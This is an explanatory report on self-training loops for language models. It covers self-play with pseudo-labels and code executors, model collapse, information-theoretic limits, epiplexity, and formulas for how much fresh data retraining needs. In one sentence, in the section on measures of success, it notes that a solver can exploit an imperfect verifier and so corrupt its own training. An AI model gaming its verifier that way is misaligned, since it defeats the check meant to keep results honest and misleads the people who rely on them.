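# Fresh external data as a requirement for sustained self-improvement

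## Self-training loops and what counts as fresh external data

In a self-training loop, a language model generates data, trains on some of it, and repeats. Each pass is called a round. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and training changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. Data that a model generates is called synthetic data. External data is anything that enters the loop from outside the model, including human writing, problem sets, answer keys and the output of programs that run code.

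Interest in self-training loops comes largely from a shortage of human data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that on current trends training sets will grow as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Expert answers are also expensive to collect, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that human feedback may carry too little information once a model has caught up with the people who give it. A loop that improved indefinitely on its own output would avoid both limits, but one that needs a steady supply of new external data would avoid them only if something cheaper than human writing, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, can provide it.

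### One problem through one round

In a school problem, a baker fills 17 boxes with 24 rolls each, then sells 39 rolls. How many remain? The answer is 17 × 24 − 39 = 369.

In self-play on problems, the model writes this task itself. It has two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that tries to solve them. These can be one network under two prompts or two copies of the network. The solver produces several solutions to the baker's problem, which differ because generation involves chance. Suppose six of ten attempts end in 369, three end in 379 after a slip in carrying, and one ends in 447 because it added the 39 instead of subtracting it.

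Next, a verifier judges each output. The verifier can be a person, a model, a program that runs code, or a proof checker. Here, a calculator would be enough. Without one, the loop can treat the most common answer, 369, as correct. That makes 369 a pseudo-label, an answer whose only support is that most of the model's own attempts agree on it.

The simplest way to update the model's weights is to train on the six approved solutions as though a person had written them. Many recent systems instead use reinforcement learning, often an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the six approved solutions get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each approved solution scores +0.82 and each rejected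 one −1.22. Training raises the probability of the solutions with positive scores and lowers that of the rest. If all ten attempts had received the same reward, every score would be zero and the problem would have no effect on training.

For that reason, the proposer gets its own reward for tasks of medium difficulty. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets this reward at 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of attempts that match the majority answer, and subtracts a penalty for near-duplicate questions. Before the penalty, the reward for the baker's problem is 0.8 at p = 0.6. Once the solver gets the problem right every time, the reward falls to zero, and the proposer has to generate a harder one.

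### Where outside material enters

External data can enter a self-training loop at four points: the starting model, the tasks, the answers and the judgement of those answers. Three common kinds of loop differ in where they get each of these.

| | Retraining on generated text | Self-play with pseudo-labels | Self-play with an executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Outside: human text, at least in the first round | Outside: pretraining on human text | Outside: pretraining on human text |
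| Tasks | Only next-word prediction | Inside, apart from a human-written prompt | Inside, apart from a prompt and perhaps a seed example; the executor screens them |
| Answers | Inside: the generated text is its own target | Inside: majority vote | Outside: the result of running the code |
| Judgement | None | Inside: agreement with the vote | Outside: the executor's comparison |

The simplest self-training loop is retraining on generated text. A model writes passages and the next model learns to predict them, without anyone checking the passages or comparing them with known answers. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) started each round's language model from random weights, so information could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

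R-Zero is the standard example of self-play with pseudo-labels. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver attempts each one ten times. A question enters the training data only if three to seven of those attempts match the most common answer. A filter that decides which generated tasks may enter the training data is a gate. Nobody supplies questions or answers, but the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, and a person wrote the prompt telling the proposer to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

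*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a vote instead of the proposer's own answer because proposer and solver usually come from the same pretrained model, so neither deserves more trust. Voting also has a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if attempts are independent and each is right with probability above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as attempts multiply. With eleven attempts and a probability of 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time. At 0.4, if all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and more attempts lower that figure. Attempts by one model are also not independent, since they share its misconceptions, and R-Zero's gate selects exactly the questions on which the solver is divided. When Huang and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with answers from OpenAI's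 GPT-4o, which they treated as a perfect annotator, the share that matched fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with an executor, a program that runs code. In its loop, the baker's problem would become a short function that multiplies two numbers and subtracts a third, with the inputs 17, 24 and 39. Python runs the function and returns 369, so the proposer never needs to know the answer. Python also serves as the gate, admitting a task only if the code runs without error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The solver then predicts the output, and Python checks the prediction. In other tasks, the solver must infer the input or the function instead. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers to curated questions and answers. Every one of Python's outputs is external data by the definition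 above, and the loop also starts from a pretrained model. Zhao and colleagues supplied one seed program, a function that returns its input unchanged, though they report that the model could have begun without it.

Self-training systems vary in how much they take from outside. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the proposer takes given problems that the solver has not yet solved and writes easier variants of them. The compiler for Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, judges the attempts, so outside material enters through both the tasks and the judgement. *CARE* (2026), a production system for customer-service agents, uses more outside help. An outside frontier model diagnoses the agent's failures, engineers repair some of them, and a person approves each new version, but its developers still call it self-improving. At the other extreme, *Self-Play Pretraining with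 Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes even the pretrained starting model. Two networks begin from random weights. One writes small programs, an interpreter runs them, and the other learns to predict the resulting bytes. The interpreter is the only outside component during training, although the team chose settings such as the learning rate by checking results on human text and DNA.

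### External to what, and new to whom

Whether a signal is external depends on where one draws the boundary of the loop. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, count a signal as external if it influences which outputs the loop keeps or reinforces and the model's current output distribution does not determine it alone. By this test, a Python interpreter is external, but a majority vote among the model's own outputs is not. A judge model is external while its weights stay fixed, but stops being so if developers retrain it on the loop's own output, because its verdicts then begin to change with the model.

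A stronger teacher model brings what it learned from its own training data, including errors. It is external to its student's training loop, but internal if the loop is defined to include both models. For example, the "real" data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language tests was TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The stories were external to the small models trained on them, but the tests provide much less evidence about whether language models in general can do without human writers.

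An old document that the model already saw in pretraining is also external, but it adds little that is new. It can still restore rare facts or phrases that the model lost in later rounds, or provide grounding, which means tying tasks or answers to something outside the model, such as a document or the result of running a program. A new human essay can contain events, opinions and vocabulary that no model has seen, but its claims may be false. A Lean check reliably establishes whether a proof follows from its premises, but not which theorems are worth proving.

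Fresh data is external data that the loop has not used in earlier rounds, counting pretraining as an earlier round. A document the model saw in pretraining is therefore external but not fresh. A checker with fixed rules, such as Lean, can keep producing fresh data as long as the loop supplies new proofs, because each new proof gets a verdict that no earlier round contained. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is easier to predict. If the solver succeeds on 60% of some type of theorem, a verdict carries about 0.97 bits; at 99%, it carries about 0.08.

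*RemoteZero* (2026), a self-training system for geospatial reasoning, shows that external data can stop being fresh when it is reused. With a fixed set of training data, its test accuracy rose from 63.19% to 71.29% between the first round and the sixth, but the last round added only 0.52 points. When the developers doubled the accumulated data at each stage, accuracy kept rising. The queries were external in both runs, but only the growing pool kept supplying new ones. The developers attribute the leveling off mainly to the finite pool, which seems right, though the comparison rests on one dataset. The method in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) turns to external samples once the closed loop yields little further improvement, and stops when those samples no longer help either.

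Suppose H is the original human data and S₁, S₂, … are the synthetic data from successive rounds. Replacing data means training only on the newest set, Sₜ, while accumulating data means training on H together with S₁ through Sₜ. Replacing tends to degrade a model in experiments where accumulating does not. The real-data fraction, α, is the share of a round's training data that is freshly drawn from the true source. It is easy to confuse with the share of human text. If every set is the same size, then after nine rounds of accumulating, H makes up a tenth of the training data, but α is zero because nobody has collected new human text since the start.

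### Two measures of success

Research on retraining usually measures how close a model stays to the distribution of human text. The usual metric is the expected loss on real data, E[ℓ(fₜ(x))], where x is a piece of real text, fₜ is the model after round t and ℓ is a penalty for assigning x a low probability. With the standard logarithmic penalty, this loss equals the unpredictability of human text plus a term for the model's distance from the human distribution. That distance cannot be negative, so the loss is lowest when the model imitates people exactly, and a model that wrote better than people would score worse.

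Methods that train by imitation have this limit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that SPIN, which fine-tunes a model against its own previous version, provably converges to the distribution of its training data. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that, in a six-round run of a related method, benchmark scores leveled off after the third round.

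Work on self-play more often measures performance on tasks with right answers: the share of problems solved, proofs accepted, or programs that pass their tests. Only on these tasks can a model beat humans, because a proof or a chess move can be better than any that humans have recorded. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without human-annotated data. Li and colleagues cite program-search systems that found algorithms with certified guarantees better than the best human designs. However, the verifier has to be sound. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) points out that a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier, which corrupts the solver's training and any curriculum that depends on its results.

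Not getting worse is a much weaker achievement than continuing to improve, whichever definition of model collapse is used. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions across 28 papers. This report uses the term to mean error that keeps rising over rounds of training on model output. In one experiment they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because they required error to grow without bound.

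Bounded error rules out collapse in that sense, but a loop that never improves also has bounded error. A gain in every round isn't enough either, because a loop that scores 50, 60, 65 and 67.5, with each gain half the last, improves forever and never reaches 70. Scores on a fixed test must eventually level off, at 100% if not before, so sustained improvement has to mean solving harder problems over time. This requires a supply of harder tasks as well as a way to check answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that self-play on Python tasks stayed stable with a strict gate but still hit a ceiling, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems.

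## Theory: whether a closed loop can gain information

According to a common argument, a model cannot improve by training on its own output, because that output contains only information the model already had. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory.

The inequality concerns mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces an observer's uncertainty about X. If X, Y and Z form a chain, X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so an observer cannot learn more about X from Z than from Y.

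For example, suppose it rains in a village on half of all days, and a diarist records each day's weather correctly 90% of the time. Each entry then provides 0.53 bits about whether it rained. If someone copies the diary and gets a random 10% of the entries wrong, the copy matches the real weather on 82% of days and provides only 0.32 bits per entry. A perfect copy would keep all 0.53 bits, but no method of copying could add more without another source, such as a neighbor's diary.

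### The argument, premise by premise

Let W be a fact that could have turned out differently, such as the result of an election, and let Qₜ be the model after round t. The argument has three premises:

1. The text that Qₜ generates depends on W only through the model's weights. The rest is chance, unrelated to W.
2. The next model, Qₜ₊₁, depends only on Qₜ and that text.
3. A model improves only if it gains information about the world.

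If the text and the next model have no source other than Qₜ, then W → Qₜ → Qₜ₊₁ is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality gives I(W;Qₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W;Qₜ). The same holds for every later round, so the model can never gain information about W. If improvement requires such a gain, the loop cannot improve the model.

Many real loops have sources of information other than the latest model. A loop that accumulates data keeps the original human text, so a later model can relearn a fact that an earlier one lost. The ceiling is then the information in that text and the starting weights, not what the latest model retains. Li and colleagues call a loop "information-closed" if everything after a given model state comes from that state and internal randomness. They add that finite samples and limited model capacity usually make the inequality strict, in which case a closed loop loses information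 as it runs. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) uses "closed" more loosely, for a system that does not collect observations of the real world. A loop with a code interpreter could meet this definition but not Li and colleagues'.

### Zenil's condition on the external share

Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, applies the argument to a model that learns by imitation. Let P be the true source, such as the distribution of human text. If αₜ is the real-data fraction in round t, the training data is the mixture

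P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

The next model is the available distribution closest to this mixture in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for another.

If α is zero and imitation is perfect, the model does not change (Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ). With a finite sample, the model gets worse. A phrase with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. If it is missing, a model that memorizes the sample will never generate it again. Zenil concludes that the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, falls on average in every round. In the proof, Zenil assumes that the model can fit its sample exactly. Real language models give unseen phrases some probability, so they should lose variety more slowly.

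By Zenil's theorem on the external share αₜ, collapse requires αₜ → 0. If αₜ stays above some fixed positive number, however small, and the model can represent any distribution, Qₜ converges to P. With a constant share α, a fraction (1 − α)ᵗ of the initial error remains after t rounds, so a 10% share removes 90% of the error in 22 rounds.

A share that shrinks to zero does not guarantee collapse, because, as Zenil points out in the introduction, it can still provide unlimited correction in total. In the idealized loop, the remaining fraction of the initial error is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₜ), which falls to zero exactly when the shares add up to infinity. If P supplies half of the data in round one, a third in round two, a quarter in round three and so on, the remaining fraction after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), and the model still converges to P. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth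 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever. Noise makes the condition stricter, because a vanishing share lets the model drift away from P when each round adds new random error of constant size.

The theorem is about stability, since even a model that converges to P only matches its source and then stops improving. Zenil's conclusion about self-improvement is also narrower than the paper's subtitle, *The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*, because the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". A loop can get its external signal from a proof checker, the rules of a game or laboratory measurements, even if nearly all its training text is synthetic. An automated scientist that ran its own experiments would not be a closed loop, even though it might need no human help.

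Zenil argues that to sustain improvement, a model must be able to construct explicit hypotheses, such as programs, equations and causal models, and test them against something it does not control. A language model could in principle do this. In a small experiment, Zenil found that a learner could become perfectly consistent with evidence it had generated itself while getting no better on outside tests. With independently verified observations, the learner kept improving until it recovered the underlying mechanism. It needed fewer cycles when it chose its observations than when it received random ones.

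### Why computation matters

A model can improve without gaining information as Shannon defined it, because his measure doesn't include the computation needed to work something out. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633, but recovering the factors by trying primes in order takes 24 attempts. If each prime has a thousand digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could factor the product in a practical amount of time. Yet only one pair of primes gives that product, so by Shannon's measure the product leaves no uncertainty about its factors, and revealing them would provide zero bits.

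A self-training loop can use this. A proposer can pick two primes and give the solver their product to factor, and the original primes are certain to be the right answer. The loop needs nothing from outside except arithmetic. Majority voting can also help without new information. When six of ten attempts at the baker's problem gave 369, the weights already favored that answer, but it took ten attempts to find this out. Training on the result lets the model give the answer in one attempt. Such gains run out once the attempts all agree.

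Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. It is based on compression. One way to send someone a dataset X is to send a program that models the data, followed by whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimizes the total length in bits,

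|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the expected length of the data for a recipient who already has the program. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of the best program. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random. Epiplexity is therefore the structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either quantity. A string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity.

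Deterministic processing cannot raise Shannon entropy, but it can raise both of these quantities. A one-way permutation is a function f that reversibly scrambles n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to invert. If X is a random string and Y = f(X), the pair has n bits of Shannon entropy, whichever string is predicted first. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, practical computations), predicting Y and then X leaves more apparent randomness than predicting X and then Y, by a margin that grows faster than log n. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, which is standard in cryptography but unproved.

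That theorem concerns time-bounded entropy, and a model learns nothing from apparent randomness alone. The evidence that processing can raise epiplexity comes from experiments with cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The simplest kind has 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30. Their loss on rule 54 kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was much higher than for the other two rules.

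An observer with unlimited computing power could apply rule 54 forty-eight times. A more limited one has to learn which shapes form, how they move and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. In a related test, a model could work through the intermediate steps. Once it had enough computing power, it seems to have found the short step-by-step solution, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

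Even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format is harder because the model has to work out the moves from the final position, and it had higher epiplexity at large computing budgets. Models trained on it matched the others on chess puzzles and were considerably more accurate at judging which side had the better position.

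Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not measure whether structure is useful for a given task. They also proved only that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, which is very slow. The case that a loop can create a lot of useful structure therefore depends on experiments. Cowsik and colleagues tested this directly and found that what their networks learned from self-generated programs helped them predict natural data they had never seen.

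### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

AlphaZero is the best-known system to improve through computation without human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero was given only the rules, started from random play, and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore continuations, so it chooses better moves than the network would alone. The network then trains on the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next search stronger. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero needed about 44 million games of chess, or nine hours of training, to beat Stockfish, then the best chess program.

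In principle, the rules of chess determine the best moves. They state which final positions are wins, losses or draws, and one can work backwards from there. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply this to every position and play perfectly after reading the rulebook. By Shannon's measure, AlphaZero's games therefore added no information about the best moves. But chess has far too many positions to work through, so the rulebook alone is of little practical use. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's trained network stores megabytes of information, although both the rules and the training algorithm are simple to describe.

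AlphaZero shows that a system can keep improving without human examples, which is consistent with Zenil's theorem. The rules determine who won each game, and the network cannot change them, so every result is external data, like the output of a Python interpreter. If the rules are counted as part of the loop, the loop is closed, and the data processing inequality still holds because the games contain no information about chess that the rules do not imply.

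The knowledge AlphaZero gained was also narrow. The same method worked for all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Each game needed its own rules and training. No amount of self-play could have revealed which openings human players prefer.

### Learnable information in self-play

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies epiplexity to self-play with language models. It treats the proposer, solver and verifier as three uses of the same pretrained weights. None of these roles has information that the others lack, but writing or checking a task is often easier than solving it, just as multiplying is easier than factoring. Training on such tasks can turn what looked like noise to the solver into structure it can use. But the tasks have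 to be within the solver's reach. Most solvers would learn no more from the product of two huge primes than from a random number. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop keeps improving only if the learnable information in its data, which they estimate by epiplexity, increases from round to round.

They tested this with the three kinds of code task from *Absolute Zero*, in which the solver has to work out a program's output (deduction), its input (abduction) or the program itself (induction). Three Qwen models proposed tasks, and Qwen2.5 models of various sizes trained on them as solvers. They roughly estimated epiplexity as the area between a solver's loss curve during training and its final loss. By this estimate, induction tasks had far more epiplexity than the others, and stronger proposers wrote tasks with more of it. As solvers grew larger, the measured epiplexity rose and then fell, which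 Liu and colleagues attribute to the largest models memorizing the data instead of learning its patterns.

In a second experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters went through nine rounds of self-play. The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, but epiplexity did not grow steadily on any of them.

| Task | Solver's reward, first and last round | Epiplexity in rounds 1 to 9, in thousands of bits |
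|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.30, −0.15 | 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77, 474 |
| Abduction | 0.15, 0.94 | 49, 49, 49, 163, 50, 178, 181, 183, 49 |
| Deduction | −0.04, 0.32 | 146, 156, 149, 157, 45, 45, 152, 152, 160 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the large swings as a sign of unstable task generation that is not reflected in the rewards. But the figures for each kind of task fall into two fairly narrow groups, such as about 77 and 460 for induction, and the jumps between them may be an artifact of the measurement. The method trains a model on the data in several passes and reports the figure from the pass that gives the shortest total description. A small change in the data could change which pass is chosen, and so change the figure sixfold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewards can rise without a steady rise in epiplexity, but only weak evidence that the tasks themselves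 varied so much.

Liu and colleagues propose three requirements for sustained improvement. The first is asymmetric co-evolution, which means using the improved solver to update the proposer and verifier so that tasks and checks keep pace with it. The second is capacity growth, which means giving the model more parameters or more computing time per answer, because an observer with a fixed budget can extract only so much structure. The third is proactive information seeking. A loop without outside contact can use only what its weights contain, and they think a fixed collection of documents doesn't solve this because the loop ends up training on the same material repeatedly. They suggest that the proposer should instead find where the solver fails, search for relevant documents, and write tasks that require them. The documents serve as context for the tasks, not as text to imitate.

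None of the experiments added these three remedies to see whether improvement continued. AlphaZero became superhuman with a network of fixed size and without seeking outside information, so not all three can be necessary when a game has exact rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to co-evolution currently works only in domains where answers are easy to check, and that epiplexity is not yet widely validated.

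*When Updating Stops Being Learning* defines learnable information gain in another way. It fits a small language model to the text of the previous round, then measures how much worse this model predicts the new round's text than the old. If pₜ is the distribution of text in round t and H is Shannon entropy, then with an exact fit the gain is

KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁).

This measures novelty regardless of structure, so a round of random strings could score highly. Those strings would have almost no epiplexity. Neither measure depends on truth, so a detailed, consistent but false history of a country could score well on both.

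### What only outside data can provide

Computation cannot replace observation, and here the data processing inequality applies in full. Let Q₀ be the starting weights and R the fixed rules or checker that the loop can consult. Everything the loop generates is the result of computation on Q₀, R and random numbers, so for any fact W,

I(W; everything the loop generates) ≤ I(W; Q₀, R).

This holds for any number of rounds. Computation can make more of the information on the right-hand side usable, but cannot add to that information.

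How much this limit matters depends on the subject. The axioms of arithmetic are few but imply endless theorems, so a loop with a proof checker would never run out of true statements to discover, although it might not find the interesting ones. A model can also combine facts it learned separately, for example by working out someone's age at an event from two dates. But it can't derive how many rolls a bakery sold yesterday, the results of most new experiments or the text of a new law from programs or old documents. To know such things, it needs new observations for as long as the world keeps changing.

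Generating more guesses does not get around this. Suppose ten candidates stood in an election after the model's training ended, and nothing in its weights favors any of them. The model could write ten reports, each naming a different winner, and one would be true. Nothing inside the loop could identify the true report, and a vote among the model's attempts would only reinforce whichever name came up most often by chance. One reliable sentence from outside naming the winner would settle the question, and it would provide only about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

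## Theory: how much real data repeated retraining needs

A closed loop cannot learn new facts about the world, but that alone does not determine how fast its errors grow or how much real data would keep them in check. To calculate both, theorists study models simple enough to solve exactly.

### Linear regression under three data rules

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, solved the loop for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label is

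y = x·w* + ε,

where w* is a fixed list of d true weights and ε is random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates w* by least squares from T real examples, and the noise makes its weights slightly wrong. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the expected squared error of its predictions, measured against noise-free labels, is

E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

With 100 numbers per input and 1,101 examples, E₁ is 0.1σ².

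Under the replace rule, the first model generates new labels, with new noise of the same size, and the next model trains only on those. The first model's weights are w* + N₁, where N₁ is the error caused by the noise in round one. The next model can at best recover these weights, and it adds its own error, giving w* + N₁ + N₂. After n rounds the weights are w* + N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ. The errors are independent and average zero, so when the total is squared, products such as N₁·N₂ cancel out on average. Each remaining square contributes E₁, so the expected error is nE₁. In the example, it reaches σ² after ten rounds. If the signal in the labels is only as strong as the noise, a model that predicted zero for every input would by then do just as well.

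Generating more data in each round slows the decline but takes more computation. If round i uses iT synthetic examples, its noise contributes only E₁/i, and the total becomes E₁(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows like log n. Dohmatob and colleagues stress that this does not avoid collapse, because the sum has no upper limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues applied the same analysis to the accumulate rule. In their version, every round reuses the same T inputs with new labels, and least squares on several sets of labels for the same inputs gives the average of the separate fits. In round two, the original labels alone would give w* + N₁ and the synthetic ones w* + N₁ + N₂, so the combined fit is w* + N₁ + N₂/2. This model labels the data for round three, which alone would give w* + N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃. The average of all three fits is w* + N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3, and the pattern continues. Squaring gives a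 total error of

E₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times E₁.

| Rounds | Replace, constant size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error, E₁*

By round 1,000, the original labels make up only 0.1% of the accumulated data, and no fresh data has been added since the start. Those labels are still enough to bound the error, although every round makes the model slightly worse.

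Error can stay bounded even with purely synthetic data if the sets grow fast enough. If round i uses i²T examples, its noise contributes E₁/i², and the total has the same limit as under accumulation. But round 1,000 then needs a million times as many examples as round one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that any growth faster than linear works for a broad class of estimates. Its simulations began with 100 real samples from a gamma, exponential or normal distribution. The estimates drifted away from the true parameter when the synthetic sets stayed the same size, but not when the sets grew as the round number to the power 1.1. In the regression model, that exponent would cap the error at about 10.6 times E₁.

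All these formulas assume more examples than weights. Dohmatob and colleagues found a different failure when there are fewer examples than weights, even if the synthetic labels contain no noise. With 300 weights and 150 examples, a model can learn only the part of w* that its examples determine, and least squares in its usual form sets the rest to zero. If every round uses new inputs, the squared length of the weight vector halves each time, leaving less than 0.1% after ten rounds. It halves only in the first round if every round reuses the same inputs.

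### Mixing in fresh data

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, found an exact formula for a retraining loop that receives fresh data. They used a very simple language model, which estimates the probability of each possible next word after a given context, such as "the baker sold", by counting how often that word follows it.

The first model, in round 0, counts n₀ real samples. In round t, the model counts nₜ new samples and forgets the old ones. Each sample comes from the true source with probability αₜ and from the previous model otherwise, and nothing marks which is which. Let Rₜ be the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Then

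Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ)R₀ + ((nₜ − 1)/nₜ)(1 − αₜ)²Rₜ₋₁.

To see why, take a single word with true probability p, to which the previous model assigns q. A new sample is this word with probability m = αₜp + (1 − αₜ)q. The new estimate varies for two reasons. The previous model's error carries over, which contributes the variance of m. Since p is constant, this equals (1 − αₜ)²Vₜ₋₁, where Vₜ₋₁ is the variance of q. Counting a finite sample adds m(1 − m)/nₜ. Because q is correct on average, m(1 − m) averages p(1 − p) minus the variance of m. Adding the two contributions gives

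Vₜ = p(1 − p)/nₜ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − αₜ)²Vₜ₋₁.

Summing the variances over all words gives Rₜ. The first model had only the counting error, so the terms p(1 − p) add up to n₀R₀, and substituting this sum gives the recurrence.

Suppose every round, including the first, uses 1,000 samples. With a constant share α, the error approaches R₀/(1 − 0.999(1 − α)²).

| Real-data fraction, α | Fresh samples per round | Limiting error |
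|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 R₀ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 47.9 R₀ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5.2 R₀ |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1.33 R₀ |
| 1 | 1,000 | R₀ |

Without fresh data, the error at first rises by about R₀ per round, roughly as in the regression model, and reaches 96 R₀ after 100 rounds. It levels off only because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. At 1,000 R₀, the model produces the same word every time. A model with bounded error can therefore still be useless, so how large the bound is matters more than whether one exists.

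A 1% share of fresh data removes 95% of that limiting error. But with a constant sample size, no mixture beats the first model, because it had 1,000 real samples and every later model has fewer. Bakshi and Chakraborty call any limiting error above R₀ collapse, so by their definition even the loop with half fresh data collapses, since its limiting error is 1.33 R₀. It would not count as collapse under a definition that requires error to keep rising.

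The synthetic samples in these mixtures reduce error because they preserve some of what the previous model learned from real samples that the loop has since discarded. A model trained on just 100 fresh samples would have an error of 10 R₀, and adding 900 synthetic ones lowers this to 5.2 R₀.

This means that filters that try to remove synthetic text, which Bakshi and Chakraborty also consider, can increase the limiting error even when they raise the share of real data, because they leave fewer samples. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 samples are real, and a detector keeps 90% of the real samples and 30% of the synthetic ones, with mistakes unrelated to the word in question. The real share rises from 10% to 25%, but only 360 samples remain, and by the recurrence the limiting error rises from 5.2 R₀ to 6.3 R₀. With enough extra data to leave 1,000 samples after filtering, the limiting error would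 fall to 2.3 R₀.

### When the samples grow

If α stays fixed and the sample size grows without limit, however slowly, the error goes to zero. This is because the counting error vanishes and each round multiplies the inherited error by at most (1 − α)².

For a large sample, the error settles near

n₀R₀/(nₜα(2 − α)).

This equals R₀ when the number of fresh samples per round, αnₜ, is n₀/(2 − α), which is about half of n₀ if α is tiny and all of n₀ if α is 1. If the first model was trained on 1,000 real samples, keeping the same quality takes roughly 500 to 1,000 new ones every round, and adding synthetic data cannot reduce that below about 500. Halving the error takes about twice as many fresh samples per round, so in this scheme continued improvement requires a growing supply of fresh data, while a constant supply only keeps the model stable.

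It is the number of fresh samples that has to grow, and their share can shrink. Bakshi and Chakraborty proved that the error goes to zero whenever the shares αₜ add up to infinity and the values 1/nₜ have a finite sum. One such case is αₜ = 1/t with nₜ = t², where round t contains about t fresh samples. Multiplying the recurrence by t² gives

t²Rₜ = n₀R₀ + (1 − 1/t²)(t − 1)²Rₜ₋₁,

so t²Rₜ grows by slightly less than n₀R₀ per round, and Rₜ falls roughly like n₀R₀/t. With nₜ = t instead, each round contains only one fresh sample on average, and the error never falls below about a third of n₀R₀.

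A loop with a vanishing share of fresh data uses that data inefficiently. By round 100 of the t² schedule, it has received 5,050 fresh samples, but its error is about the same as if it had used only the last 100. A model trained on all 5,050, without any synthetic data, would have about one fiftieth of the error. The vanishing-share result is still reassuring for a developer who collects text from the web and cannot tell which parts a model wrote, but it is not a reason to prefer such a mixture when the real data can be identified and kept.

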